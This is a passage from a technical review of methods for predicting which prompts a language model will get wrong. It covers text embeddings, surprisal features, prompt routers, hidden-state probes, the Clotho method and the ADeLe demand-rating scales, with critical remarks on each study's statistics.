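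The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The researchers tested the predictors on other MMLU-Pro questions, then on all 5,761 questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They had no BIG-Bench Hard results for three of the 41 models, all versions of GPT-4o.

Even on MMLU-Pro, most pairs scored only slightly above or below guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. No representation was consistently better than the others, so 3,072-dimensional embeddings from a modern model had no reliable advantage over counts of word sequences. XGBoost's probabilities were less accurate than those of logistic regression, which suggests poor calibration. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as predictors, but these weren't competitive, and the results appear only in the project's code repository.

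The predictors were of limited use for refusing risky questions. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could accept a fair share of the questions, but the most accurate model already answered 75% of them correctly. The share fell drastically at a tolerance of 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%.

Results were lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and the best pairs there were not the ones that did best on MMLU-Pro. A tester who picked a predictor by its MMLU-Pro score would therefore have had little reason to think it was a good choice for new tasks.

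These scores look worse than those from the experiment with 100 reference questions, which also used embeddings. This is probably because the larger collection in that experiment combined 22 datasets, which a predictor could learn to tell apart, while MMLU-Pro has one format throughout.

### Surprise at a particular phrase

A surprisal feature can describe one part of a prompt, which a single embedding of the whole text can't easily do. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tested whether such features predict misreadings. They used seven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets in which the right reading of a phrase depends on its context:

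- DICE contains idioms that appear in exactly the same form in literal and figurative sentences.
- MOH-X and TroFi contain verbs that are either literal or metaphorical.
- PUB 14 contains names that stand for something related, such as "Washington" for the US government.
- ConMeC does the same with common nouns, such as "glass" for the wine in it.

Each model had to interpret the phrase without worked examples, and a wrong answer counted as a failure. The failure predictor, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, used the probabilities that the same model had assigned to the words of the sentence.

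Mi and colleagues computed four measures for each token. Two are surprisal and entropy, the model's uncertainty about which token comes next. Another, which they call the contextual influence score, measures how much a token helps the model predict the next one:

$$\text{CIS}(t_i)=\log_2 P(t_{i+1}\mid t_{\le i})-\log_2 P(t_{i+1}\mid t_{<i}).$$

In the example, "bucket" has a probability of 1/2 after "He finally kicked the". If its probability were 1/1,024 directly after "He finally kicked", the word "the" would have a score of $-1-(-10)=9$ bits.

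The last measure, confidence-weighted surprisal, adds a penalty to ordinary surprisal. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the model's predictions and a reference that gives the actual token a probability of 0.9. Mi and colleagues wanted to penalise predictions spread thinly over many tokens, but when the actual token's probability is held fixed, their formula gives such predictions a smaller penalty. Suppose the vocabulary has 101 tokens and the actual one has a probability of 0.5. The penalty is 0.74 bits if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 100 tokens, and 4.06 bits if it all falls on one of them.

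The sentence-level predictor received the average and maximum of each measure, eight numbers in all. The localised version also received features of the marked phrase, the words next to it and the rest of the sentence, along with features suggested by linguistic theory. An idiom should become more predictable as it goes on, so one feature is 1 if surprisal falls through the phrase, as it does in "kicked the bucket" (7, 2, then 1 bits). Another is the rise in surprisal from the phrase's last word to the word after it, which is $7-1=6$ bits when "yesterday" follows "bucket".

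The baselines were average log-probability, the average of the highest probability at each position, and Oddballness, a published score for anomalous tokens. Mi and colleagues reported F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives the neural network's F1, as a percentage, for a large and a small model.

| Model and features | DICE | MOH-X | TroFi | PUB 14 | ConMeC |
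|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, log-probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sentence-level | 5.7 | 9.5 | 26.1 | 88.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, localised | 27.6 | 11.8 | 35.2 | 84.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, log-probability | 85.3 | 76.6 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentence-level | 84.8 | 71.1 | 89.2 | 78.7 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, localised | 81.9 | 64.2 | 84.6 | 76.6 | 98.8 |

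The high F1 scores for Llama-3.2-1B on ConMeC are misleading. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, a predictor that always predicts failure has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. Llama-3.2-1B fails on 97.8% of inputs, so this predictor would get 98.9%, the same score as every baseline and the sentence-level features. Identical scores from such different features suggest that the classifier learned to predict failure every time. The F1 scores of zero can also mislead, because a classifier may flag nothing when failures are uncommon, even if its scores rank the inputs usefully. AUROC would have measured that ranking.

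In the detailed results from Mi and colleagues, the gains from sentence-level features were in the larger models. For the three models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, the neural network did better with these features than with log-probability in only one of 15 comparisons. These results don't support the paper's description of the gains as especially visible in small models.

Localised features further improved failure prediction for the larger models. The researchers think this is because a capable model handles most of a sentence well but goes wrong at a particular phrase, while a small model's errors show up in its predictions for the whole sentence. Averaging surprisal over a prompt can hide a local problem. If the surprisal of "bucket" rose from 1 to 7 bits, the average would rise by 1 bit in the six-word example but by only 0.1 bits in a 60-word prompt. The maximum wouldn't change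 in either case, because "finally" already has a surprisal of 9 bits.

Some of the advantage may come from having more features, since the localised set had at least 64. The method also requires someone to mark the risky phrase. These datasets include the marks, but ordinary prompts don't, so a tester would need a way to find risky phrases automatically before using the method on real traffic.

When Mi and colleagues removed one measure at a time, the neural network's performance usually fell most without contextual influence or entropy. Removing contextual influence cut the F1 for Qwen2.5-14B on ConMeC by 28 points. Confidence-weighted surprisal contributed least, as expected given its overlap with the other measures. But some removals raised F1 by 10 points or more, so the ranking of the measures is uncertain.

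### Difficulty in the wording and in the problem

In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of GSM8K school maths problems. They ran a small DeepSeek model 100 times on each of 7,450 training questions and 1,294 test questions. They forced it to answer after every 16 tokens of reasoning, up to 256, and recorded how often it was right at each point. A fine-tuned copy of the model then predicted these success rates from the text of the question.

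The fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of 0.444 with the measured rates, compared with 0.742 for a predictor that used hidden states. When sorting questions into easy, medium and hard, the fine-tuned model was right 66.3% of the time. This is only 7.6 percentage points better than always choosing "medium", which would have been right 58.7% of the time because 760 of the test questions were medium. OpenAI's o4-mini, given the question and one example of each class, was right 41.6% of the time. It had little chance of guessing the boundaries between classes, because Brown and colleagues had set them from the small model's success rates.

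A program can compute the difficulty of a formal planning problem from its structure. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) defines difficulty as the number of steps in the shortest plan. It compares several estimates of that number on three kinds of problem, two involving stacked blocks and one involving deliveries. A classical planning heuristic, which estimates the work needed by assuming that no action undoes anything, had an average rank correlation of 0.931 with the length of the shortest plan. Counting the goals not yet met gave 0.802, and counting the objects gave 0.657. The paper's own neural network, which compared a problem's embeddings and structural features with those of solved problems, reached 0.400.

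These results are for plan length rather than a language model's failures, and they leave out problems that a search program couldn't solve within 12 steps. Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on 40 block-stacking problems and replaced the names of actions and relations with meaningless tokens to separate the effects of wording and structure. The shortest plans stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 problems, but structural features alone can't predict any of it.

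In the largest study of wording, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They classed a question as safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 linguistic properties.

The researchers then estimated how each property changes the odds of a riskier label when the other properties stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

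| Property of the question | Odds of a riskier label multiplied by |
|---|---|
| lacks specificity | 2.38 |
| has several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| uses negation | 1.36 |
| uses rare words | 1.10 |
| uses specialist terms | 1.00 |
| has a clear, checkable answer | 0.33 |

The main effects kept their direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time. After adjusting for the dataset and the other properties, they found that a lack of specificity raised the chance of a risky label by about 20 percentage points. Grading may explain part of this increase, because a vague question can have several defensible answers while the answer key lists only one. Computing these features also required calls to GPT-4o, which is a lot of computation for short questions that GPT-4o can answer in a sentence.

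Longer questions were less risky across the full set, with a rank correlation of −0.274 between length and risk, but they were riskier among open-ended questions. The mix of datasets is the likely cause of this difference. Only 8% of questions that came with a passage containing the answer were risky, compared with 44.5% of open-ended ones. If the passage makes a question both longer and easier, length would predict lower risk in the pooled data even if length itself did not reduce risk.

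### Recognising the source instead of the difficulty

Embeddings identify the source of a question far more precisely than length does. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, measured this on two collections used to test routers, which choose a language model for each prompt. In RouterBench, which combines seven datasets, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own dataset, and in SPROUT, which combines six, 97.3% did. A router that looked up each prompt's dataset and chose the model with the best record there performed about as well as far more elaborate routers.

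A failure predictor can take the same shortcut by learning each dataset's typical failure rate. Embeddings may help much less within a dataset. Debnath and colleagues found that embeddings of planning problems of the same kind were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction).

The shortcut stops working on prompts from a new source. Torti and colleagues removed one dataset at a time from the training data and tested on its prompts. On average, 78% of a prompt's nearest neighbours in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT then came from a single other dataset, which was rarely the best guide to how the models would perform. After a deduction for cost, routing by nearest neighbours scored 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT, no better than always using the best single model (0.6618 and 0.7575). The experiment tested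 routing rather than failure prediction, but both rely on the same neighbours.

Simple features can fail in the same way. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router that relied mainly on prompt length. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% on familiar data to 39.2% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. It sent 621 hard questions to the smallest model and only one question to a larger model than it needed. But the router had learned almost nothing even on the familiar data, where always choosing the smallest model would have been right 79.3% of the time.

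Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, separated what a predictor learns about a question's source from what it learns about the question itself. They measured the difficulty of 800 questions in eight categories, such as coding and office work, by the share of 26 language models that failed each one. They then trained several difficulty predictors, with and without examples from the category being tested. These predictors used a language model's hidden states rather than features computed from the text, but the shortcut is the same. The table shows how often the best predictor identified the harder of two questions, calculated from the paper's correlations.

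| Pairs compared | Category in training data | Category unseen |
|---|---|---|
| from all sources | 80% | 56% |
| from the same source | 70% | 64% |

The predictor fell from 80% to 56% on unseen categories, where guessing would give 50%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the drop, because the 56% pools the scores of eight separately trained predictors whose scales don't match. On unseen categories, the predictor mostly lost its ability to distinguish sources that are hard on average from easier ones, but it still ranked questions within a source fairly well.

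Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring predictors within each source. The shortcut still helps a tester whose inputs all come from known sources, because it shows which sources to test most. It is dangerous when users start sending a new kind of request, because new requests that resemble an easy source get low failure scores, as the chicanes did in the driving example.

Some tests on new datasets have gone better. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, one router's combined score for accuracy and cost fell only from 73.26 to 68.88 on three unseen datasets. For each of these, the training data included other datasets from the same broad group, such as charts or science, so they differed less from the router's training data than MedQA did from the length-based router's.

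Training on more questions of the same kind may not help. When Wang and colleagues used ten times as much training data, their predictor got no better at ranking questions by difficulty within an unseen source. They suspect the limit is how much can be inferred about a question's difficulty from the question itself.

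## Features taken from inside a language model

Text features are the same whichever model answers the question. Hidden states depend on both the prompt and the model, so they could in principle be used to predict which questions a particular model will get wrong.

### Reading a hidden state

A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model's layers then run in order, each updating the hidden state at every position using the hidden states at that position and earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

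Testers usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, because earlier positions contain no information about what comes after them. Chat models add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the answer starts. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several of these positions at every layer and kept the combination that worked best on held-out questions. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured pass rates was 12.5% lower with a layer halfway through, and 38.8% lower with a layer one-third of the way through.

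A linear probe turns the hidden state $h(x)$ into a chance of failure:

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}} .$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and training gave $w=(0.5,\,1)$ and $b=-1$. For a prompt with $h=(2,-1)$, the sum is $1-1-1=-1$, which gives a 27% chance of failure. For a prompt with $h=(3,1)$, the sum is 1.5, which gives an 82% chance.

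This is the same logistic regression that testers use on text embeddings, with different inputs. Training fits only $w$ and $b$ to the pass and fail labels and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe with thousands of weights can easily fit noise in a few hundred labels, so researchers usually penalise large weights.

A probe can also learn from difficulty labels instead of the model's own results. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of this form on the difficulty levels that come with a set of maths problems and used it to decide how many answers to sample.

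Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states of the questions a model got wrong, did the same for those it got right, and scored new questions along the line between the two averages. With the sign set so that a high score means failure,

$$w=\mu_{\text{fail}}-\mu_{\text{pass}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=\frac{(h(x)-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

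where $\mu$ is the midpoint. The score is positive when a question lies closer to the average failure. It ranks questions without giving a chance of failure, but it needs few labels. On trivia questions, 160 examples gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

### When a pass over the prompt is cheap

A language model can process the whole prompt in one pass, but it needs another pass for every token it writes. If a 200-token maths problem leads to 10,000 tokens of reasoning, reading the hidden state after the prompt takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a full run. Yoon, Kim and colleagues needed a few minutes to read the hidden states for a set of test inputs, compared with several days to generate all the answers.

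Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose which of five models, or settings of a model, would answer each competition problem in the MATH dataset. This method answered 92.1% of the test set correctly and cost $12.56, including a pass over every prompt by each candidate. Always using the most accurate candidate would have cost about $40 and answered 92.0% correctly.

A probe saves little computation when the answer is short relative to the prompt, as when a model names the topic of a news article or answers a one-sentence question about a long contract. Most of the computation then goes into processing the prompt, which the probe also requires. The probe can still reduce the amount of grading, which matters if people do the grading.

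Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide hidden states, so an outside tester has to use those of another model.

### An early result on trivia, arithmetic and code

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added a small output layer that turned the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability of success. For training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They also retrained the rest of the language model, which a probe would leave unchanged, so the predictor was a second model as large as the one under test.

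The table gives results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. The last two columns are for a version trained on the first four tasks, so only the school maths problems in GSM8K were new to it.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
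| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were poor. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three-quarters. On story completion, the trivia predictor gave every item a low chance of success, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The arithmetic result is encouraging for a tester who only needs a ranking, but AUROC also dropped a lot on the other new tasks.

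The predictions responded to information in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%. That chance rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question.

### Modelling the inputs that pass

Clotho, developed at KAIST in South Korea and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is for a tester who has thousands of inputs for one task but can grade only a few hundred. Yoon, Kim and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including correcting misspelt words, repairing broken data files, finding syntax errors in code and adding up the odd numbers in a list. They counted an input as passing if more than half of ten answers were right. The method works as follows:

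1. The tester supplies about ten inputs that the model usually gets right.
2. Clotho reads their hidden states and reduces each one to about ten numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most.
3. It describes the passing inputs as a set of bell-shaped clusters, known as a Gaussian mixture. The density is $p(h)=\sum_k \pi_k\,N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread.
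4. It picks ten more inputs for the tester to run and grade. Five are the inputs whose cluster is most uncertain, and five are far from everything chosen so far.
5. It updates the clusters and repeats step 4 until the tester has graded 500 inputs.
6. It ranks the remaining inputs by $-\log p(h(x))$, so those least like the passing inputs come first.

On average, the 500 graded inputs made up 5.4% of a task's inputs. On the rest, Clotho had an average AUROC of 0.716 across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its best result was 0.905, for syntax errors with Gemma 2 9B, and its worst was 0.571, for labelling parts of speech with Mistral 7B. Of the 100 inputs it ranked as riskiest, about 80 failed, compared with about 39 of 100 random inputs.

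A simpler method that assumes a single cluster had an average AUROC of 0.655. It did worse on the broken data files, where passing inputs form several clusters, because it treated easy inputs far from the main cluster as risky. It was usually slightly ahead on the two spelling-correction tasks, where the inputs form roughly one cluster.

The 5.4% figure understates the work, because each label came from ten runs, so 500 labels took 5,000 runs. Clotho's score is also only a ranking, so a tester who wanted to use it for importance weights would first have to convert it into probabilities of failure, using graded inputs.

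Yoon, Kim and colleagues didn't compare Clotho with simple properties of the text either. When the task is to add up the odd numbers in a list, a count of those numbers might predict failure as well as Clotho does. They did test the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, a form of surprisal. It was little use for predicting failure on most tasks, and on two tasks the more predictable prompts failed more often.

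### Using one model's hidden states to test another

Yoon, Kim and colleagues also used rankings learned from the open models to find failures in closed ones: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The first 100 inputs in a ranking contained 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 in a random hundred. The benefit varied widely. In 500 tests of Claude Haiku on misspelt words, Gemma's ranking found 187 failures, while random testing would find 59. Mistral's ranking did worse than random testing in 500 tests of GPT-4o mini on broken data files, finding 8 failures when random testing would find 15.

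If one model's hidden states can predict another's failures, much of the information in them must be about how hard an input is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. For each model, they trained two predictors of its trivia results, one starting from A and one from B. Both predictors of A's results had an AUROC of 0.863. For B's results, the AUROC was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A.

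*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images. Across image conditions, predictions from one model's hidden states correlated at 0.44 with the part of that model's accuracy that was specific to it. Predictions of the same quantity from two other models' hidden states did nearly as well, at 0.35 and 0.33. The predictors had only about 70 conditions to learn from at a time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between using the model's own hidden states and using another model's.

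These results are encouraging for testers who can't read the hidden states of the model under test, but less so for testers who hope to find weaknesses that no other model shares.

### Probes compared with text features

Hidden states are worth using only if they predict failures better than features that take less computing power. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with question length and with TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to words that few other prompts contain. On problems from a US school maths competition, the probe's predictions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the model's success rates, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.27 for length. TF-IDF was much better at predicting how hard students found the problems, with a correlation of 0.72, but the probe was better still.

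The advantage was smaller for code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for TF-IDF and 0.64 for length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.881 for a probe, but compares it only with prompt length, which scored 0.657. That comparison probably exaggerates what hidden states add, since word counts can do much better than length.

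Sometimes a probe has no clear advantage over a fitted uncertainty score. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts where a model is prone to misleading shortcuts in physics. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of TF-IDF, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the model's entropy. With 135 families of questions, the 95% interval for the latter difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends testing a probe and a fitted uncertainty score on the same questions before deciding that the probe is worth the access to the model that it needs.

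Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the probe had an advantage only on new datasets. On held-out trivia questions, a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings slightly outperformed it. When they applied both to other factual questions without retraining, the probe's AUROC beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 on people's birth years, and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. They conclude that hidden states contain information about a model's own abilities that the question's text lacks. But they didn't try another language model's hidden states, which might have worked just as well.

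### Why the signal weakens on a new task

Yoon, Kim and colleagues used Fisher's discriminant ratio to measure how well passing and failing inputs separate when the principal components come from a different task. The ratio divides the squared distance between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. For misspelt words, it fell from 0.736 with components from the same task to 0.314 with components from classifying news articles. For broken data files, it fell from 0.101 to 0.015 when the components came from another task.

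The likely reason is that a hidden state reflects the task much more strongly than the difficulty of the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine distance between hidden states was 0.03 within a task and 1.13 between tasks. The components fitted to news articles keep the directions in which news articles differ, which have little to do with how hard a misspelling is. Clotho drops the other directions, and this can remove most of the difference between easy and hard misspellings. Inputs from a new task may also be so far from all the clusters fitted to another task that easy and hard inputs look equally unusual.

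A linear probe can also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained on trivia may rely mostly on obscure names to predict failure, and a maths problem about selling clips contains none. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia-trained probes ranked simple sums far better than the alternatives did, but none of them predicted failures on GSM8K well. A model can answer "What is 5 plus 2?" immediately, as it can a trivia question, while GSM8K problems take several steps.

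Probes transfer better between related tasks, although the direction matters. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort had an AUROC of 0.761 on GSM8K when trained on GSM8K, and 0.710 when trained on MATH. Its AUROC on MATH fell from 0.845 to 0.662 when it was trained on GSM8K instead of MATH. The probe trained on MATH, the harder set, transferred better, perhaps because the model failed on more of those problems.

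How well a probe works on a new dataset also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes moved between three datasets without retraining. The Llama model's probes kept 81% of their advantage in accuracy over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Gemma and Qwen models' probes did worse on average than that guess. A tester who moves a probe to a new task therefore needs some graded inputs from that task to check that the probe still works.

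### When the model reasons at length

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that AUROC for gpt-oss-20b falls from 0.78 to 0.64 at high reasoning effort. Both figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and the fall looks different when broken down by dataset. The table also includes the school competition problems, which they tested separately.

| Dataset | Test problems | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, medium effort | AUROC, high effort |
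|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| School competition | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025. At high effort, the model failed on only two of those problems, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. A small neural network seemed to recover most of the loss because it scored 0.858 on those AIME problems, but it did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence that the failures left after long reasoning are predictable. The MATH result is much better evidence, because the linear probe's AUROC there was no lower at high effort than at low.

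The decline on the school competition problems is too large to be caused by a few unusual questions. Part of it may come from the probe having fewer failures to learn from at high effort. It was trained on 640 of these problems, which at the model's measured accuracy would include about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort.

Long reasoning may also make failure harder to predict because the model has not settled on an answer when it finishes reading the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's final answer before it starts reasoning. Their AUROC was 0.988 or higher on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. However, a probe can recognise a type of problem that the model often gets wrong without predicting the model's answer, which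 may be why the results on MATH held up.

### Predicting which combinations fail

A probe needs a finished prompt, but in *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong, before anyone had written a prompt that combined them.

The method of Lu and colleagues assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. A model has far more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so the directions can't all be at right angles. In theory, a perfect decoder could still identify the concepts present if there were only a few at a time. Lu and colleagues argue that a real model decodes imperfectly, and that errors are more likely when the directions are close together. If two directions are only 10 degrees apart, a mixture of both looks much like a larger amount of either one.

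They measure this with a score called compositional interference. For a set $S$ of directions $a_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert .$$

For two directions at right angles, the score is 0. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the score is 0.25.

In one test, Lu and colleagues predicted whether a model would fail on two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. They took one hidden state from a prompt about who wrote *1984* and another from a prompt about George Orwell's birth year, and used the angle between the two states to make the prediction. They kept only cases in which the model answered both parts correctly, so any failure came from combining them.

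The method didn't work until Lu and colleagues corrected for prompt format and task type. Hidden states cluster by both, and these clusters had a large effect on the angles. Within each pair of clusters, closer directions went with more failures. But the pairs also differed in their typical angles and failure rates, which reversed the relationship when the researchers pooled them. They corrected for this by subtracting each cluster's average from its hidden states before measuring the angles. For Llama-3.2-3B, which failed on 78.4% of the combined questions, the correction raised AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.873. A random ranking would score 0.784.

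In another test, Lu and colleagues predicted failures on combinations of facts and languages. They took the direction for each fact from an English prompt and a set of directions for each language from ordinary text in that language. With 2,000 facts and ten languages, a tester could score 20,000 combinations without translating the prompts. The scores predicted Llama-3.2-3B's failures better than chance in all ten languages. The gain was largest for Dutch, where AUPRC was 0.419 against 0.219 for a random ranking, and smallest for Korean, at 0.769 against 0.710. In two other models, the scores did better than a random ranking for 19 of 20 model-language pairs. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because it was trained on so much Chinese text that it can recall facts without going through English.

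Lu and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple commands such as "jump twice" to check other explanations. In 11 of 13 settings, failure correlated more strongly with interference than with how often the concepts appeared in the training data. Interference also generally correlated with failure among commands of the same length. In one model that failed on only 1.5% of commands, AUPRC was 0.076, five times the chance level, though some other models showed much smaller gains over chance.

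They then trained 75 such models on identical data, with different random starting values. For each model, they compared its own interference ranking with those from the other 74. On average, the model's own ranking came 42nd, counting from the worst, where 38th would be expected by chance. The ranking therefore contains some information about the individual model, but another model's ranking was nearly as good.

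The method saves less testing than the examples suggest. Lu and colleagues chose which layer to use by checking 10% of the combined questions, so a tester still has to write and run some of them. For a two-step question, the tester also has to know the answer to the first step. The scores were less reliable for whole topics than for single facts, with a statistically significant relationship in only five of the ten languages. In two of the three models they tried on two-step questions, the questions with the highest interference scores weren't the hardest.

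Lu and colleagues didn't compare interference against simple text features as a predictor of failure on the language-model tasks. A two-step question about an obscure author might be hard regardless of the angle between the model's representations of its parts. The method also needs a task that divides into known concepts, and an ordinary user's request doesn't come with a list of its concepts.

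## Ratings of what each input demands

Few prompts come labeled with the concepts they combine, but a reader can usually tell what a prompt requires, such as arithmetic or a doctor's knowledge of drugs. A person or a language model can rate each requirement on a scale, and a failure predictor can use the ratings as features. A rating for arithmetic should mean the same thing on a physics exam as in a spreadsheet, so a predictor that uses ratings is more likely to work on questions from a new source than one that uses embeddings.

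The largest test of this idea is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the full account and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, about a year after the preprint. Some of the researchers had built the early random forest that predicted GPT-3's failures.

### Eighteen scales

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5+. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover factors that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of error for someone who guesses or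 follows obvious cues. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options and 100% for a good open-ended one.

Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for it. GPT-4o read each test question with each rubric and assigned a level. In one logic puzzle, the solver is told how five groups overlap and must work out what follows about two of them. The ADeLe team suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds for this puzzle.

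The table gives some of GPT-4o's ratings for two questions from the test set, one about a 58-year-old male patient and one about a population.

| Scale | Patient question | Population question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 1 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 0 |
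| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |

The levels are meant to be comparable across scales because they are all defined by how many people could answer a question. A question's level is the lowest $l$ for which a random group of $10^l$ people has a 95% chance of including at least one person who gets it right. (The paper says the highest $l$, but larger groups are always more likely to include a solver, so it must mean the lowest.) By the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule, a level-3 question is one that between 0.3% and 3% of people could answer.

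Nobody checked the levels against real groups of people, and some look doubtful. The paper's example of level 4 for understanding other minds is the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. Most adults pass that test easily, but level 4 should mean that fewer than 1 in 300 would. The mismatch matters little for predicting failures because a random forest uses only the order of the levels on each scale.

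To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated samples of 50 questions per scale and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. People who hadn't worked on the project might agree less.

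### Ratings compared with word vectors and fine-tuning

The team collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including chemistry, law exams, olympiad maths and date arithmetic. They ran 15 language models on the questions: six from OpenAI, five Llama models and four small Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

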